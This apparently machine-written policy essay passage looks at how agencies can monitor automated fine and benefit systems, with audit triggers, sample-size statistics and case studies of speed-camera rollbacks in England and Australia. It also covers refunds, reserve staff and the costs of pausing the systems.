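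Where people still review cases, the planted errors described earlier can show whether reviewers who rarely disagree with the machine are still examining the cases. Suppose the agency plants 20 errors a month and reviewers normally catch 80% of them. A trigger set to go off when they catch fewer than 12 would give a false alarm in about 1% of normal months. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the trigger would have about a 75% chance of detecting the drop in any given month.

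Time per case is available immediately, and a very short time shows that a review was impossible. On one day in 2020, a Revenue NSW employee approved a list of 7,386 people. Even a full eight hours would have allowed less than four seconds per person. A longer time doesn't prove that a review was careful, since a file can be open while no one is reading it. An agency could time a few careful reviews and treat anything much faster as full automation.

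### Groups and changing cases

An acceptable average can hide a high error rate in one group. If a group makes up 10% of cases, 300 random audits will include only about 30 of its members, and the chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of them is about 26%, so the agency has to sample each group separately. Comparing two groups takes even larger samples. Auditors would need about 770 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 3%.

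Differences in how often groups contest decisions are a poor measure of unequal treatment, because a group that struggles with official letters may object less often even when the automated decisions are worse for it.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software gets 1% of simple cases and 5% of complicated ones wrong. If complicated cases grow from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%. Replacing the software might not help, but sending the complicated cases to people would.

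An agency can detect such a shift within days because it only has to count cases, without knowing which decisions were wrong. In New York, the share of recordings that Verra discarded rose from 36.6% in 2022 to 41.5% in the first half of 2023. A large increase in missing and temporary number plates contributed to the rise. The cameras had also been operating at night and at weekends since August 2022.

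For case mix, the agency should choose as its trigger a change big enough to matter, such as a doubling in one type's share, rather than any statistically significant change. With 100,000 cases, a rise in one type from 10% to 10.5% would be far too large to put down to chance but might make no practical difference.

### Single errors serious enough to act on

Some errors should prompt action the first time they occur. If a tribunal finds a calculation unlawful and the software applies it to everyone, the ruling is evidence about every case. A rule requiring the agency to suspend income averaging after the first tribunal ruling against the practice, unless the agency appealed promptly, could have ended the damage from Robodebt years earlier.

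Auditors who check only whether the machine read the evidence correctly can also miss a fault in the procedure. South Australian police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth A$4.7 million because of a compliance problem with mobile cameras (Cedar News, *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines*, 2026). The drivers may well have been speeding, so rechecking the photographs might not have revealed the problem.

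Acting on a single case is risky because a dramatic error can be a fluke. A pause of a few days would give staff time to look for the same fault in other decisions. One vehicle in Maryland had 287 recorded violations, 278 of them after its registration had expired. A person should have reviewed the case much earlier, whether the owner was a persistent speeder or someone had copied the number plate.

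### A set of triggers

An agency that rolled back whenever any of these signals moved would roll back too often. Ten independent signals that each gave a false alarm in 1% of months would together produce about one false alarm a year. It makes sense to reserve immediate rollback for measured errors and serious single faults, and to respond to most other signals with an extra audit.

The values below are for an agency that issues 2,000 fines a week. No experiment has compared these triggers with alternatives. "Calculated" means the value follows from the statistics above once the agency has chosen a normal rate.

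| Signal | Measurement | Trigger value | Action | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in errors | Errors in 500 random audits a month | 11 | Return the affected type of case to people | Calculated; the normal rate of 1% is a judgement |
| Slow rise in errors | Running total of monthly errors above six | 8 | Return the affected type of case to people | Calculated; same judgement |
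| Faulty device | Errors in 26 tickets from one camera | 2 | Switch off the camera | Calculated from Baltimore's claimed 0.25% |
| Contest rate | Objections to one week's fines | 152 | Audit 300 of that week's fines | Calculated; the normal rate of 6% is evidence from Western Australia |
| Overturned decisions | Reversals for the same fault in a month | 3 | Check the rule and search for similar cases | Judgement |
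| No response | People unaware of the decision, out of 100 contacted | 10 | Have a person examine unanswered cases | Judgement |
| Reviewer accuracy | Planted errors caught, out of 20 | Fewer than 12 | Audit recent reviews and reduce workloads | Calculated; the normal rate of 80% is a judgement |
| Reviewer speed | Median time per case | Half the time a careful review takes | Treat the cases as fully automated | Judgement |
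| Gap between groups | Error rates from 770 audits per group | 2 percentage points | Return the worse-affected group's cases to people | Sample size calculated; acceptable gap is a judgement |
| Case mix | Share of each type of case | Double its usual share | Send the extra cases to people until an audit is complete | Judgement |
| Serious single error | Confirmed unlawful rule or irreversible harm | 1 | Pause all decisions that share the fault | Judgement, supported by evidence from Robodebt |

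## What does a rollback involve, and why is it hard?

In November 2026 South Australian police withdrew roughly 8,400 mobile speed camera fines because their tests of the cameras had not met the required standard since the law changed on 6 November 2025. The police say the cameras measured the speeds accurately. Cedar News puts the value of the fines at A$4.7 million, or about A$560 each.

The fault came to light almost a year later, on 28 October 2026, in the court case of a motorcyclist caught at 168 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. The police changed their procedures the next day and, after taking legal advice, withdrew the fines about a month later.

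### Why small cases rarely expose a shared fault

Someone with an A$560 fine has little reason to find out whether the police tested the camera properly. If a lawyer charged A$3,000 to look into it, a driver certain to win would still end up A$2,440 worse off, unless the court awarded costs. The drivers had A$4.7 million at stake in total, but none had enough at stake to justify hiring a lawyer. A rider caught at twice the speed limit has much more to lose, and so more reason to check.

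Something similar had already happened in South Australia. WhichCar reports that police there abandoned 125 prosecutions and stopped using handheld laser guns after three legal challenges, one of them by a motorcyclist caught at 126 km/h in a 60 km/h zone. A minor case can expose a fault common to many others if the defendant is determined enough. In 2020 a man took a red-light fine to the state's Supreme Court and won, because police had never tested the camera with a vehicle passing through on red.

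A stakes threshold could make such discoveries rarer. If people decided the serious cases using different evidence, a successful challenge to one of them would reveal nothing about the automated cases. To avoid this, an agency could use the same equipment and tests above and below the threshold, or pay a lawyer to challenge a few small cases each year as thoroughly as a serious one.

An institution should also check its systems whenever the law changes. SBS's *SA police refund more than $1 million* reports that South Australian police charged 3,373 companies a fee of A$300 between July 2011 and January 2014, although legislation had withdrawn the fee in 2011. An internal audit found the mistake.

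### Six steps on England's motorways

Some English motorways have speed limits that change with the traffic. GB News' *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* reports that, after a software upgrade in 2019, the cameras updated around ten seconds after a sign changed. A driver could therefore obey the displayed limit and still trigger a camera.

In a December 2025 ministerial statement, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood reports about 2,650 false activations out of roughly six million camera activations since 2021. At that rate, a random audit of 300 activations would have had only a 12% chance of including a false one. The fault emerged after someone challenged a speeding offence on the M5.

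The response included all the main steps of a rollback:

1. **Stop new decisions.** On 17 October 2025 National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the motorways, told its supplier to stop sending the affected data to the police.
2. **Switch to human handling.** National Highways arranged extra traffic patrols, and the police continued to use other methods, such as mobile cameras.
3. **Find every affected case.** National Highways identified errors back to 2021, and the minister told it to continue back to the 2019 upgrade.
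4. **Refund people without waiting for complaints.** The police undertook to contact those affected. Highways News' *Thames Valley Police comment on National Highways camera issues* quotes one force telling drivers that they did not need to do anything.
5. **Undo the knock-on effects.** The government promised to remove penalty points and remedy incorrect prosecutions.
6. **Set conditions for restarting.** The cameras could not resume until National Highways and the police had put a fix approved by the Home Office, the interior ministry, in place.

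Finding the affected cases can take longer than stopping new ones. Police chiefs avoided some of this work by cancelling every case still in progress on the faulty cameras, whether or not the fault had affected it. Tens of thousands of drivers no longer had to attend speed awareness courses. If these cases were wrong as often as camera activations in general, only about nine in every 20,000 were mistakes. The police let many speeding drivers off but avoided prosecuting anyone on evidence they could not yet trust.

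A rollback can be narrower when the agency knows which decisions the fault affected. In Victoria, police withdrew only fines from one intersection, for two months of 2022 and speeds up to 60 km/h, according to Fines Victoria's *Update on infringements issued at the intersection of Nepean Highway*. Limiting a rollback this way depends on good records. Fully Loaded's *Sapol SE Freeway fines backdown over testing process* reports that South Australian police dropped 153 court cases and cancelled 56 notices because they had not kept test records properly, although they said the tests were correct.

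Reversing a decision often affects other institutions. When New Zealand police decided to reverse up to 650 camera fines, they had to notify the Ministry of Justice about any awaiting a court hearing or already in collection, as 1News' *Speeding fines of $50,000 to be paid back after camera error* (2025) explains. Otherwise, one agency could cancel a fine while another kept collecting it.

A rollback cannot undo some effects. A software fault in Canberra's traffic cameras affected 623 drivers, and officials decided not to withdraw the fines. The Canberra Times' *'Doesn't give a damn': ACT govt's speed camera botch-up revealed* quotes later government advice that this decision was "unfortunately incorrect". By then some drivers' penalty points had triggered Canberra's automatic three-month licence suspension.

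England offers compensation for this kind of harm, but not automatically. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 21st January 2026* (2026), the transport minister Lord Hendy said drivers could contact National Highways if they had evidence of costs, such as those from losing a licence. Someone who lost work three years ago may no longer have the paperwork. A fixed payment for each week of wrongful disqualification would reach more people, though it would be too low for some of them.

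### When is it safe to restart?

In 2020, South Australian police retested all 134 red-light cameras in Adelaide by driving a police vehicle through each red light under controlled conditions. The Canberra Times' *SA speed cameras back in operation* reports that the police finished testing in the same month as the court ruling and treated fines issued from 8 October as valid. The condition for restarting was clear because the court had identified exactly what was missing.

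England's cameras were harder to fix. The government announced an approved fix in December 2025, but *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) found that it was still being tested ten months later. Those tests then uncovered a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked the system's type approval, which certifies that the equipment is suitable for enforcement (Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*).

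If the cameras had restarted with only the first fix, they might have produced a new set of wrongful fines. An agency therefore has to test the whole system before restarting it, including parts unrelated to the original complaint.

### People who had already paid

Western Australian police prosecutors abandoned hundreds of contested camera cases because they saw no reasonable prospect of conviction. In a September 2026 statement, *AI Camera Fines Dropped — But What About Motorists Who Paid?* (Freeman, 2026), the opposition's road safety spokesperson complained that drivers who had simply paid were watching others have "identical fines withdrawn".

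Freeman has a political interest in the complaint. The fines may also have differed, and prosecutors could have dropped some cases because of facts about one driver or passenger. But the state government did not say how many cases prosecutors had dropped or what was wrong with them, so drivers who had paid their fines could not tell whether the same problem affected them.

Other rollbacks have treated these drivers differently.

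| Rollback | People who had not paid | People who had paid |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light cameras, South Australia, 2020 | Police withdrew the fine | Not included in the announced withdrawal |
| One intersection, Victoria, 2022 | Police withdrew the fine | Automatic refund |
| Motorway cameras, England, 2025 | Police cancelled cases in progress, even if unaffected | Refund only if the fine was wrong |

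Under the English approach, if two drivers were caught speeding by the same camera in the same week, the one who paid promptly would be worse off than the one whose case was still open.

People who pay a fine usually rely on the agency to have valid evidence, which weakens any argument that paying settles the matter. If only those who hold out benefit from a rollback, the agency also gives people a reason not to pay next time. An agency might also argue that a driver who really was speeding does not deserve a refund because of a technicality, but that applies equally to speeding drivers who have not paid.

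The fairest rule separates shared faults from individual ones. If a fault makes every fine from a camera invalid, the agency should refund everyone who paid. If the agency withdraws one fine because of the facts of the case, it should search for other cases with the same facts. Western Australia, for example, could use software to find everyone who paid several seatbelt fines for the same day, without asking them to apply.

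### Lost staff and backlogs

If an agency has to return 10,000 cases a week to human reviewers, and each case takes ten minutes, the reviewers will need about 1,667 hours a week.

| Assumption | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone spends 40 hours a week on cases | 42 |
| Everyone spends 30 hours a week on cases | 56 |
| As above, but a fifth of staff are on leave, ill or training | 70 |
| As above, and the agency clears a 12-week backlog within a year | 86 |

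If the agency needed 12 weeks to hire and train its reviewers, a backlog of 120,000 cases would build up, as the last row shows. A manager could cut the number of reviewers needed from 70 to 28 by allowing only four minutes per case, but the Los Angeles court's reviews were that short and missed serious defects.

Keeping 70 people idle in case the software fails would cancel much of the saving from automation. A reserve of 14 is more realistic. They could carry out random audits in normal times to keep their skills up to date. In an emergency, they could decide about 2,000 cases a week. The agency would have to choose those cases by how much harm a delay would do, and hold or drop the rest.

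Germany's tax officials are close to such a reserve because they still examine some returns. But their superficial checks in Rhineland-Palatinate suggest that someone also has to check a reserve's work. England's extra patrols, a different kind of reserve, allowed some enforcement to continue but could not take over the cameras' work case by case.

### Revenue, contracts and reluctance

Western Australia's seatbelt fines were worth about A$1.1 million a week in the programme's first six months. A two-week pause would have cost the state over A$2 million, and refunding everyone after six months would have cost up to A$29 million. The potential refund bill grows every week, so an agency that delays has more reason to keep delaying.

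An automatic trigger can start a rollback without a decision from managers who would have to explain the lost revenue. South Australia's testing rules come close to one, since a fine is invalid if the camera was not properly tested. But the rules were applied only when somebody went to court. Software could apply them earlier by refusing to issue a fine unless the camera has a recent test that meets the current law. Triggers based on measured error rates have been tried less, and neither Baltimore nor Queensland appears to have set a rate at which fines had to stop.

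Contracts can also make it expensive to switch a system off. National Highways bought its cameras on the basis that they would keep their type approval. When the Home Office revoked that approval, National Highways said it would stop using the supplier, Verra Mobility, for enforcement. Other agencies could also make contracts depend on continued approval, and could add a right to suspend the system without penalty while they investigate a suspected fault.

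The power to revoke approval also lets the Home Office, a body outside the agency, stop a system. Courts can do the same, but only if someone brings a case. The NSW Ombudsman could only make findings and recommendations about Revenue NSW's bank orders. However, the Home Office acted 13 months after National Highways paused the data, so its power did not prevent any of the 2,650 false activations. To act before the agency does, an outside body needs regular test results and complaint data.

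Reluctance to admit a mistake caused much of the earlier delay. Ames quotes an independent review, the Westall report, which found that National Highways first learned of an issue in January 2025, nine months before the pause. The review identified ten missed opportunities. Its explanations include limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the scale of the problem and "voices not heard".

Even after the pause, ministers waited two months to tell the public. Lightwood says they feared that people would drive differently if they knew about the problem before a solution was ready. That is a legitimate safety concern, but drivers with wrongful penalties had to wait too. A fixed limit on secrecy, such as 30 days, would give an agency time to arrange patrols without letting it decide how long to delay.

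A sunset clause ends permission to automate on a set date unless someone renews it. This puts the burden on the agency to show that the system works. A time limit alone may not be enough, as the dispute over extending France's street-racing trial suggests. The clause would offer more protection if renewal required published results from random audits. The agency would also need its reserve staff ready before the date, or lawmakers might renew the permission just to avoid a backlog.

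### The danger of rolling back too easily

Returning cases to people does not always reduce errors. If a machine's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, it makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, but hurried new reviewers who get 3% wrong would make 300. The trigger for a rollback should depend partly on how accurate the available reviewers are, as measured by random audits of their decisions. But if the software applies an unlawful rule, a low average error rate cannot justify deciding more cases under that rule.

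A pause can also do harm. The motorway pause probably let some dangerous drivers escape punishment. National Highways assessed the safety risk, but Lightwood told Parliament that National Highways does not routinely publish such assessments (*Motorways*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare the danger with the harm from wrongful fines.

Pausing automated decisions can hurt the people whose cases are delayed. A driver usually loses nothing if a speeding fine arrives late, but someone whose benefit is late may have no money for rent. In a small claim, a pause helps a defendant who owes nothing but hurts a plumber waiting to be paid. Agencies can therefore set a more sensitive trigger for pausing automated penalties than for automated payments.

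Institutions can also roll back automation for only some outcomes. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit applications a week, approving 8,000 and refusing 2,000, and an audit finds too many wrongful refusals. The 14 reserve reviewers can decide 2,000 applications a week, so if they had to take all of them, 8,000 people a week would join a queue. If the software kept approving applications and the reviewers decided only the proposed refusals, they could keep up, and the faulty software would no longer refuse anyone on its own.
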